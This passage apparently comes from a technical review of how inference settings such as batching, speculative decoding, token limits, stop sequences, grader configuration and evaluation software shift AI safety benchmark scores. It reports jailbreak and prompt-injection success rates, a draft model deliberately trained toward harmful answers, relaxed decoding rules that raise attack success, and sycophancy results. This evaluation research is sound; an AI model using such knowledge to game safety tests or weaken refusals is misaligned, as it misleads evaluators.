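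The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Models whose text changed more often also had more label changes (a correlation of 0.91). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a consistent scorer changes a label only when the text changes. This larger experiment also still used automatic scoring. But comparing texts takes little work and needs no grader, so it is a reasonable way to decide which models to test further.

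To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first experiment. With vLLM's ordinary kernels, 22 of the labels changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or text changed. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused the changes, at least for these small models on one type of GPU.

A separate experiment tested whether safety results depend on which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 labels that changed, 28 changed towards unsafe answers, which is too lopsided to be chance if the changes were independent. However, Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. A small effect is therefore still possible.

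At a rate of 0.16%, batching would change one or two labels in a set of 876 prompts, the size of Larsen's. Larsen's flip rate at temperature 0 was much higher, but it included any change across five runs, as well as grader noise.

Batching can also affect safety monitors that use a model's internal state instead of its text. Khatri trained small classifiers of this kind, called activation probes, to recognise spam and the sentiment of film reviews. Changing the batch size or number format altered only 0.076% of their classifications on prompts. On generated text, it altered 12.9% of classifications when the tokens had diverged, but 0.12% to 0.15% when they still matched. The probes themselves were therefore stable, and most of the changes came from differences in the generated text.

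### How speculative decoding preserves the probabilities

Speculative decoding saves time because a large model can check several proposed tokens in about the time it takes to write one. A small draft model proposes a few tokens, the large target model computes its own probabilities for all of them at once, and the software selects which to keep.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, give a rule that leaves the target model's distribution unchanged. Let $p(x)$ be the target's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ the draft's. The software accepts a proposed token with probability

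$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$, which favours tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely. It also discards the rest of the draft, since those tokens followed the rejected one.

Suppose the target model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" 0.3, while the draft model gives each 0.5. The software always accepts a drafted "Sorry" and accepts a drafted "Sure" with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

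| Draft's proposal | Result of the check | Probability | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | Accepted | 0.5 | "Sorry" |
| "Sure" | Accepted | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | "Sure" |
| "Sure" | Rejected | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | "Sorry" |

The replacement is always "Sorry", because that is the only token the draft model proposes too rarely. The final probability is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for "Sorry" and 0.3 for "Sure", the same as in the target model.

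The same argument works for any vocabulary. The draft model proposes $x$ and the software accepts it with probability $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = \min(p(x), q(x))$. Replacements add the shortfall, $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$, because the total probability of a rejection equals the sum of the shortfalls over all tokens. The two parts add up to $p(x)$, so a poor or even malicious draft model slows generation but doesn't make it less safe.

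At temperature 0, the target model puts all its probability on one token, so the software keeps a proposed token only if it matches that token. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Checking several tokens together changes the size of the computation and therefore the rounding, as batching does.

### Testing speculative decoding at temperature 0

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether real software keeps this promise. The core of the study contains 16,783 samples from three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, run in vLLM. It used three criteria:

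- The effect size, Cohen's $h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$, had to be below 0.1 in either direction, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the safety rates with and without speculative decoding.
- An equivalence test had to show that the two rates differed by less than 3 percentage points.
- At least 99.5% of outputs had to be byte-for-byte identical for a "strong" pass. A result that met only the other two criteria was a "moderate" pass.

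Under the strict rule, 90.66% of 2,859 outputs were identical to those from the target model alone. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding, and 10 of them had a different safety label. About half of the prompts tested safety, so with roughly 1,400 comparisons, the average safety rate would have moved by only about 0.7 points even if all 10 labels had changed in the same direction.

The equivalence test passed in 25 of 27 comparisons. The other two were capability tests on which both versions had perfect scores, so the usual confidence interval formula did not work.

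Kadadekar also trained the draft model to prefer harmful answers, which lowered the draft's own refusal rate on held-out harmful requests from 93% to 2%. When this draft was used with the unchanged target, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those with the original draft. This result follows from the proof, so the experiment mainly checks that vLLM implements the rule correctly.

In matched comparisons, the largest effect size on refusals was 0.024, a fall from 79% to 78% in one Llama pair's refusal rate. That comparison also changed the number format from float16 to bfloat16. When only speculative decoding changed, refusal rates on AdvBench were identical.

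Kadadekar chose the effect-size cutoff of 0.1 after seeing the data. This matters little for the refusal results, whose effect sizes are far below the cutoff. The cutoff is also loose: for a safety rate near 50%, it allows a change of about 5 points, so the 3-point equivalence test is stricter.

One of the reported equivalence results also looks too strong. With bfloat16, one Qwen pair's safety rate on jailbreak prompts rose from 40.8% to 43.5%, which the study counts as equivalent to within 3 points. Showing equivalence when the difference is that close to the margin would take roughly 8,000 paired comparisons, but this pair had about 4,000 samples across all the tests combined. The data therefore support equivalence only within a wider margin.

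The study also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests with speculative decoding. Kadadekar did not run the same model without it, so we can't tell from this result whether speculative decoding changed the refusal rate. The study also did not test any temperature above 0. The proof covers higher temperatures, but a software error that only affects random sampling would not have appeared in these tests.

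### Relaxed rules are less safe

Some systems accept more of the draft's tokens than the strict rule allows, which speeds up generation but changes the output probabilities. One method divides the target's probability by a leniency factor below 1 before comparing it with the draft's. In the two-token example, a factor of 0.75 raises the chance of accepting a drafted "Sure" from 0.6 to 0.8, and the chance of outputting it from 0.3 to 0.4.

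Another method, typical acceptance, keeps any proposed token to which the target model assigns a high enough probability. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that the result is the draft model's distribution, restricted to those tokens. If both tokens in the example qualify, "Sure" has a final probability of 0.5, and a draft model more inclined to comply could raise it. Kadadekar tested typical acceptance and found at most four changed labels among 953 prompts for each model pair. But vLLM's version behaves almost like the strict rule at temperature 0, so that result is weak evidence about higher temperatures.

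Other relaxed rules do reduce safety at temperature 0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested six of them on 200 jailbreak prompts, 200 prompt injections, and standard coding and maths problems. They averaged each rule's results over settings ranging from cautious to aggressive. The table converts their averages back into ordinary rates.

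| Model and test | Target alone | Strict rule | Relaxed rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks that succeed | 8.5% | 15.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, jailbreaks that succeed | 10.5% | 9.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, injections that succeed | 17.0% | 18.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, injections that succeed | 18.0% | 24.7% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths problems solved | 82.0% | 81.0% | 78.5% |
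| Qwen3 8B, maths problems solved | 93.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% |

A developer who checked only the maths scores would miss most of the damage. Safety fell further than maths partly because the draft models are much worse at resisting attacks than at maths, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They found that early tokens matter most, so their method applies the strict rule more heavily at the start of a response. It lowered attack success by up to 92.4% compared with existing methods and kept 99.8% of their speed gain.

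The strict-rule column is harder to explain. By the proof, these rates should match the target's, apart from rounding, but successful jailbreaks against Llama rose by about 7 points, or 15 prompts out of 200. Jailbreak prompts may leave the model closer to the line between refusing and complying, where rounding is more likely to change the response. Since the model initially resisted most attacks, random changes would mostly turn failed attacks into successful ones. Grader noise or a software error could also have contributed.

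### How much change can evaluators rule out?

| Optimisation | Change in safety results at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Batch size | About 0.16% of labels after correction for scoring errors; up to 2.4% in the most sensitive model before correction |
| Other requests in the batch | No overall effect found, but one below 4.7 points could have gone undetected |
| Strict speculative decoding | Less than about 1 point on average in Kadadekar's study, but up to 7 points in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
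| Relaxed speculative decoding | Large increases in successful attacks under several rules |

Batching seems the least likely to change safety results, at least for the average scores of small models that answer without long reasoning. Strict speculative decoding should be equally harmless in theory, but the 7-point shift is a reason to test each implementation, preferably with jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests. Relaxed speculative decoding needs its own safety evaluation because the target model's score does not apply to it.

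The largest gap in the evidence is how rounding affects refusals in reasoning models, whose long outputs give it more chances to change the text. None of these studies measured this effect. An evaluator could test for it by running the same harmful requests several times at each of two batch sizes, then checking whether the labels differ more between batch sizes than between repeated runs at the same size.

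## When does a score move because an answer was cut off or misgraded?

A setting can change a safety score without changing the model's willingness to help with harmful requests. It may cut off the answer before the grader can read it, or change the text so that the grader makes more mistakes. The clearest measurements of these faults come from tests of cybersecurity knowledge, where each question has a known right answer. The same faults would be harder to notice in most safety benchmarks, which have no answer key.

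### Three faults in cybersecurity benchmarks

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, found the 40-point gap between greedy decoding and sampling described at the start. It also found two larger errors that came from inference settings.

The largest score change involved a stop sequence, which is a string that makes the software end a response as soon as the model writes it. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, uses a line break as its stop sequence. This works for a model that writes "B" and then explains its choice on a new line, because the software keeps the letter and drops the rest. But Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, so the software stopped at a line break inside that reasoning and the scoring program received an empty response. The model scored 0.0% on all five parts of the benchmark. After the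 researchers removed the stop sequence, gave the model enough tokens to finish reasoning, and deleted the reasoning before scoring, its average score rose to 85.9%.

Another benchmark, SecEval, allows five tokens per answer, which is enough for a few letters, but the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft service that rejects any limit below 16 tokens. All 2,189 requests failed, so the model never received a question. The evaluation code saved each error message as an answer and searched it for the letters A to D. A few accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

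The 40-point gap arose because CyberMetric's released script did not use the settings given in its paper. The paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, but the script sets none of these and in effect uses greedy decoding. When the researchers switched to the documented settings, 274 of the 500 answers from Primus-Merged, a model specialised in security, changed between right and wrong. The two scores imply that about 237 became right and 37 became wrong. The scores of eight of the ten models moved by 3 points or less, so an evaluator who tried only those models would have thought the mismatch harmless.

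On a safety benchmark, faults like these could make a model look perfectly safe. An empty response or an error message contains nothing harmful, so most graders would probably label it safe. But a grader that searches for refusal phrases would find none and could count every failed request as a successful attack.

### Answers that run out of room

An ordinary token limit can also cut off a response. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, warns that evaluators often copy a limit from tests of models that don't reason. A reasoning model can use up that limit before it answers, especially at a higher effort level, and the attack success rate (ASR) could fall for that reason alone.

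In a pilot for *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how models find related problems, the length limit cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the prompt included extra context and 38.6% when it did not. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% over all answers and 82.9% over the complete ones. The researchers discarded the pilot.

Scoring only the complete answers would not have solved the problem, because it would have left an easier set of questions, and perhaps a different set under each setting. As the researchers raised the limit, the share of cut-off answers fell from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. They concluded that cut-offs depend on a problem's difficulty at least as much as on the limit.

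*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimates how much cut-offs could matter by multiplying the share of cut-off responses by the difference in pass rate between cut-off and complete responses. If 10% of responses are cut off, and 60% of those pass compared with 90% of the complete ones, the product is 3 percentage points. The paper treats this as an upper bound, but it is only the gap between the overall score (87%) and the score on complete responses (90%). If the cut-off responses had finished, anywhere from none to all of them might have passed, so the score could have been anywhere from 81% to 91%.

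A simple precaution is to save the stop reason, the field that records why each response ended. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of refusals in medical conversations, does this and repeats its analyses without the cut-off responses. If the result changes much, the evaluator needs to raise the limit on response length and run the test again.

### Graders that change their verdicts

A language model used as a grader has its own inference settings. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the open-source evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code calls its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. Borderline items received different verdicts in identical runs. On the worst items, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, so a single verdict was close to random.

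Setting the grader's temperature to 0 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tamba made 690 calls to graders from two providers under five sampling configurations. Even with a top-k of 1, which forces greedy decoding, the grades for one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Rounding could explain this, as it does for the models under test. Some newer graders, such as Claude Opus 4.8, can't be set to temperature 0.

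A study of automated homework grading suggests that scores may be less consistent when the grading model can't run at a temperature of 0. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the work of 23 students five times with each of four models. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0, gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for 13.0%. The two models differ in many other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

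Tamba's seven items were borderline, and most responses are easier to grade. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), a grader labelled each response five times at temperature 0, and all five labels agreed for 99.79% of responses.

Random changes in verdicts also affect an average score less than the score on a single item. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) regraded a full set of medical answers on another day. Some individual verdicts changed, but the overall conclusions did not. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, but differences between runs explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of grader explained 11% to 24%. Getting the same average from two runs of the same grader is therefore little evidence that the average is right.

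### How grader errors bias an attack success rate

A grader makes two kinds of error: it can miss a harmful response or flag a safe one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful responses. Correctly flagged responses make up $\text{TPR}\times\alpha$ of the total. The remaining $1-\alpha$ are safe, and the grader wrongly flags a share FPR of them. Adding the two gives the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use:

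$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests at both a low and a high temperature, and that the grader's TPR is 0.9 at both. At the high temperature, some safe responses are incoherent, and this raises the grader's FPR from 0.05 to 0.15. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader would flag:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
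|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Safe responses flagged | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Measured ASR | 0.135 | 0.225 |

The measured attack success rate rises by 9 percentage points although the model is no more harmful. False positives have a large effect here because most responses are safe. If only 1% of responses were harmful, a grader with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would flag about 6% of responses, and roughly 85% of those would be safe.

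These error rates are invented, but graders do make mistakes on broken text. Chouldechova and colleagues note that in Huang and colleagues' study of decoding settings, the grader flagged responses that contained only unknown-token or end-of-text markers, and Huang and colleagues had to filter them out. Incoherence could also lower the TPR by hiding harmful content, which would lower the measured ASR.

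A response's wording can also affect its grade. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that when graders judged which source was safer, apologetic language alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Howard and colleagues found that a higher temperature makes stock refusal phrases less common. A higher temperature could therefore change the labels of responses that are still refusals.

There is little direct evidence on how grader error changes with decoding settings. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), people confirmed 59% of the greedy responses a grader had flagged and 54% of the sampled responses that were the only one flagged in their set. That difference could easily be due to chance, since they labelled only 400 responses in total.

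A grader can be equally accurate under two settings and still produce scores that aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 0.5, with a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rate is 0.46 for the first system if the grader has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, and 0.60 for the second if those rates are 0.90 and 0.30. The grader makes mistakes equally often on both systems, but more of its mistakes on the second are false positives.

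Real graders can have very different error rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four open graders with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses, about 45% of which the people labelled harmful. The FPR and ASR figures below follow from the precision and recall Gao reports.

| Grader | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.16 | 53% |
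| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.13 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3% |

The first grader was trained for this task, while the other three are small general-purpose models with short instructions. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might help, and larger models might do better.

Even the HarmBench classifier's error rates depend on which responses it grades. It agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels, its accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a large Gemma model. Much of the difference from Gao's result probably arises because people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that any grader gets right. The paper's conclusion that graders are little better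 than chance therefore applies to these hard cases, not to a typical mix of responses. But the gap between the two models still suggests that error rates found for one source of text may not apply to another.

False positives also build up when evaluators sample many times. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, independently each time, a prompt with 50 safe responses has a 92% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors are probably less independent, because a grader may make the same mistake on similar responses. Even so, measuring an at-least-once rate requires a grader with a much lower false positive rate than measuring a one-shot rate.

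### How to tell a fault from a real change

The evaluator should first count how many responses under each setting are empty, contain an error message, hit the token limit or have no readable answer, because the scoring program couldn't use them. If one of these counts rises sharply between two settings, the scores are not yet comparable.

A score also depends on whether unusable responses stay in the denominator. In the cybersecurity audit, one benchmark left them out, and Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, so its official score was 100.0%, but it would have been 0.2% if all the questions had counted.

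Graders also need to be checked for cut-off output. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, one grader hit its own token limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, but the parser still found a verdict in each, so a high parse rate would have hidden the problem. *AgentAudit* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, doubled its grader's limit to 8,192 tokens because the old limit had cut off long evaluations.

When stored responses are regraded, any change in the score must come from the grading, because the text stays the same. For example, the audit applied two of RedSage-Bench's own scoring rules to the same stored answers from Primus-Merged. The model scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the right letter and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Regrading can't repair a cut-off answer, because the model never generated the missing text. The evaluator has to correct the setting that cut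 it off and generate new responses.

If the ASR differs between two settings, the evaluator can regrade both sets of responses with a second grader. The difference is more likely to be real if it remains, and probably came from the grading if it disappears. Even a difference that remains may reflect a weakness the graders share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously with each other while disagreeing with people.

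Reading the responses can reveal scoring errors that statistics miss. Gringras found that one version of the scoring code treated any standalone capital letter as the answer, so it counted the pronoun "I" as a choice. A statistical analysis of many scoring variants did not detect this error, but a comparison of paired raw outputs did. The main results were unaffected because the code used to score them accepted only letters that were valid choices.

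A small random sample may contain few difficult cases. In the cybersecurity audit, people agreed with the grader on all 80 randomly chosen decisions. They then checked 120 harder decisions, where the grader had found no answer or its grade differed from that of a simpler scoring program. They judged the grader correct on 94.2% of these.

*SafeStart* (2026), which measured how refusals change when a mixture-of-experts model uses fewer of its sub-networks, has an efficient way to choose which responses to read. For two of the models, two people labelled both responses to every prompt where the grader's label had changed, without knowing which configuration had produced which response. This catches false changes but not real ones that the grader missed, so the evaluator should also read some pairs whose labels stayed the same.

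With enough human labels, the evaluator can estimate the grader's TPR and FPR under each setting and correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the temperature example, this gives (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.10 at the low temperature and (0.225 − 0.15)/(0.9 − 0.15) = 0.10 at the high one, which removes the false increase.

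The correction only works if the evaluator uses each setting's own error rates. If the evaluator used the low-temperature FPR for both, the high-temperature estimate would be (0.225 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.206, and the false increase would grow from 9 points to almost 11. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem in comparisons between models. The correction divides a mismatch in error rates by TPR − FPR, so the mismatch distorts the estimate most when the grader is poor. In a test on biology questions, using one model's error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

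Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Precision also has to be measured separately for each setting. In the example, it is 0.67 at the low temperature and 0.40 at the high one. Multiplying by the right value gives 0.09 in both cases, slightly below the true rate because this method doesn't count the harmful responses the grader missed.

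To estimate the TPR and FPR, the evaluator needs labels for responses the grader passed as well as those it flagged. The number of labels limits how small a change the evaluator can detect. With 100 responses labelled safe per setting, a rise in the FPR from 0.05 to 0.15 would be statistically significant only about two times in three. With 300 per setting, it would almost always be significant.

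## Can a change of settings reverse which model looks safer?

Changing a setting can shift every model's score without changing their order. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 4% of requests at a low temperature, and model B to 7%. If a higher temperature adds 5 percentage points to both rates, A still looks safer. The order reverses only if the higher temperature raises A's rate relative to B's by more than 3 points.

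| | Low temperature | High temperature, same effect on both | High temperature, different effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Model B | 7% | 12% | 9% |

Statisticians call the pattern in the last column an interaction between the model and the setting. Differential item functioning is a similar problem at the level of single prompts.

A change of settings can raise models' unsafe-answer rates by different numbers of percentage points without changing their order. For example, if a higher temperature doubled every model's odds of an unsafe answer, the rates would rise by different amounts, but the safest model would still rank as safest.

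### How much of a score difference belongs to the models?

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of tests, splits the variation in scores into parts with different causes. A simple version for safety scores is

$$X_{mc} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + (\alpha\beta)_{mc} + \varepsilon_{mc}$$

where $X_{mc}$ is the score of model $m$ under configuration $c$, and $\mu$ is the mean over all models and configurations. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's own average lies from that mean. The configuration effect $\beta_c$ is the shift that configuration $c$ causes in every model. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{mc}$ is any further shift specific to that model under that configuration, and $\varepsilon_{mc}$ is random error, such as luck in sampling.

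The generalizability coefficient, $G$, is the share of variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between the models:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mc} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_c}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$, $\sigma^2_{mc}$ and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ are the variances of the model effect, the interaction and the error, and $n_c$ is the number of configurations the evaluator averages each score over. The variance of the configuration effect does not appear, because a shift common to all models can't change their order.

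Suppose the variance is 4 for models, 4 for the interaction and 2 for error. With one configuration, $G = 4/(4+4+2) = 0.40$. With four configurations, the interaction and error variances shrink to a quarter, and $G = 4/(4+1+0.5) = 0.73$. If all the effects follow normal distributions, a test under one configuration would rank two randomly chosen models correctly about 72% of the time, and a test that averaged over four would do so about 83% of the time.

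Repeating the test under the same configuration helps much less, because it reduces only the error. Even with unlimited repeats, $G$ in this example could not exceed $4/(4+4) = 0.50$. Researchers therefore estimate the variances first and then calculate $G$ for designs they have not yet tried. They call this a decision study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, uses a decision study to find out whether an audit needs more repeated runs, more models or both.

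The formula assumes that every model runs under the same configurations. If each laboratory tests its own model under its own configuration, the configuration effect no longer cancels out. With a configuration variance of 6, the coefficient for a single configuration falls from 0.40 to $4/(4+6+4+2) = 0.25$. The lower coefficient also applies when an evaluator compares a score with a fixed limit, such as a 5% unsafe rate, because a shift that affects all models can push any of them over the limit.

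$G$ also depends on how general the claim is. The value of 0.40 applies when the configuration is one of many the evaluator might have used. If the claim covers only one configuration, such as the settings of a particular product, the interaction is part of the real difference between the models in that product, and $G$ becomes $(4+4)/(4+4+2) = 0.80$. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) makes this point about essay grading, where agreement between two raters looks high mainly because both graded the same essay question. A coefficient of 0.80 means that a rerun at the same settings would probably give a similar ranking, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold at other settings.

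### Three models in all six orders

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested how easily an evaluator could reverse a comparison by making ordinary choices about the test procedure. They used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. Their five benchmarks were TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen (which tests whether a model recognises subtle hate speech) and CrowS-Pairs (which tests for a preference for stereotyped sentences). They varied four parts of the procedure:

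- the prompt template, with four versions, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning;
- decoding, which was greedy or sampled at temperature 0.3 or 0.7, with sampled scores averaged over five seeds;
- the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was zero, three or five;
- scoring, in which a program either read the answer from the model's text or compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed list of answers.

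Probability scoring does not involve sampling, so it only makes sense with greedy decoding. That left 48 configurations for each benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, which had 12 because it allows only probability scoring. This gave 612 scores across the three models.

For each pair of models, the researchers counted the configurations in which one model scored higher, $N_+$, and those in which the other did, $N_-$. Their rank-flip rate divides the smaller count by the total number of configurations, $|C|$:

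$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

A rate of 0 means the comparison never reverses, and 0.5, the maximum, means each model wins half the time. The table gives the highest rate for any pair of models on each benchmark, followed by how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Without temperature 0.7 | Without the step-by-step template |
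|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479, 5 orders | 0.472, 5 orders | 0.417, 4 orders |
| BBQ | 0.438, 4 orders | 0.500, 4 orders | 0.333, 3 orders |
| ToxiGen | 0.354, 5 orders | 0.361, 5 orders | 0.444, 4 orders |
| XSTest | 0.292, 6 orders | 0.306, 5 orders | 0.361, 6 orders |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250, 3 orders | 0.250, 3 orders | 0.000, 2 orders |

On XSTest, an evaluator could put the three models in any order by choosing the configuration. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority, so which of the two was reported as better would depend almost entirely on the configuration used.

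Some of these reversals are probably noise. The rank-flip rate counts any difference in score, however small, so two equally good models would swap places by chance and could easily have a rate near 0.5. With about 295 questions per benchmark, each score has a standard error of up to 3 points. Li and colleagues checked for noise on TruthfulQA by repeating four configurations with three random subsets of the questions, and the order of the models never changed. But each subset held 80% of the questions, so any two shared most of their questions and would probably have given the same order anyway.

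The configurations clearly had large effects. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across configurations, far more than chance could explain. Unreadable answers don't explain the XSTest result either. All six orders of the models still appeared after the researchers removed every configuration in which the program could read fewer than 95% of any model's answers.

Part of the TruthfulQA result comes from mixing two scoring methods. The highest reversal rate was 0.361 when the program read answers from text and 0 when it compared probabilities. All 12 configurations with probability scoring ranked the models in the same order, although their templates and numbers of examples differed. An evaluator who fixed the scoring method in advance would therefore see fewer reversals on TruthfulQA. But on ToxiGen and XSTest, scoring from text alone gave reversal rates at least as high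 as the mixture did.

Decoding is the only one of the four choices that is an inference setting, and it had less effect than the prompt template. Excluding the configurations with temperature 0.7 reduced the number of orders on XSTest from six to five and did not change the number on the other benchmarks. Excluding those with the step-by-step template left all six orders on XSTest but removed one from each of the other four benchmarks. One order on XSTest therefore appeared only at temperature 0.7. This does not prove that temperature alone reversed any pair, because the configurations that produced this order may also have differed from the others in template or examples. A cleaner test would compare greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.7 while keeping the models, template, examples and scoring method the same.

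The study's variance figures can also be misleading about rankings. On BBQ, the template, decoding and number of examples together explained 34.7% of the variance in scores read from text, while the choice of model explained 9.1%. The 34.7% consists of configuration effects, which shift all models together and so don't reorder them. Interactions explained another 44.8%, but this figure combines interactions that involve the model with others that don't, such as those between template and decoding. We therefore can't calculate $G$ from the published shares.

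Larger models may be more stable on some of these benchmarks. Li and colleagues repeated a small part of the experiment on bigger versions of Qwen and Yi, using greedy decoding and four configurations. On XSTest, the gap between Qwen's best and worst scores shrank from 34.6 points at 7 billion parameters to 6.8 at 32 billion, and Yi's shrank from 13.9 to 2.0. On TruthfulQA, both gaps grew. Even where the gaps shrink, a change of settings could still reverse which model looks safer, because larger models' scores may also be closer to one another.

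### Same settings, different evaluation software

Most evaluators use existing software packages instead of writing their own tests. Li and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 300 questions in each of three popular packages, using greedy decoding, 16-bit precision and no worked examples.

| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 46.0% | not available |
| HELM-lite | 61.7% | 91.0% |
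| Inspect AI | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The scores differ by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, even though the stated settings are the same. The researchers do not attribute these differences to the packages alone, because the packages run different tests under the same benchmark name. On TruthfulQA, for example, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect AI lists the answers as options and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The prompts and chat formatting also differ, and the packages may have drawn different questions.

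Sampling caused none of the gap, because all three packages scored answers using the model's probabilities. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show a reversal. But if two developers each published a TruthfulQA score from a different package, the difference between their scores could easily come more from the packages than from the models.

### Scaffolds, answer formats and graders

Gringras tested a wider range of conditions on larger models. The October 2026 version of the study contains 60,112 scored responses from six frontier models on four benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model reason in steps and call simple tools. Another added a critic that reviewed the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, had the model answer them separately, and combined the answers. The study did not test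 the effect of decoding settings, since the temperature was 0 for every model except GPT-5.2, which doesn't let users set it.

On average, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, while each of the other two scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in individual safe-or-unsafe labels, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Most of that variance comes from differences between questions, so even a small share can include large effects on average scores. For example, DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four conditions.

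Opposite effects on different models can also cancel out in an average. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
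| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points when both models answered directly, but trailed it by 13.6 points under map-reduce. With about 500 questions per cell, the 13.6-point gap is well beyond what chance would explain. The changes for Opus and Llama 4 differ by 35.6 points.

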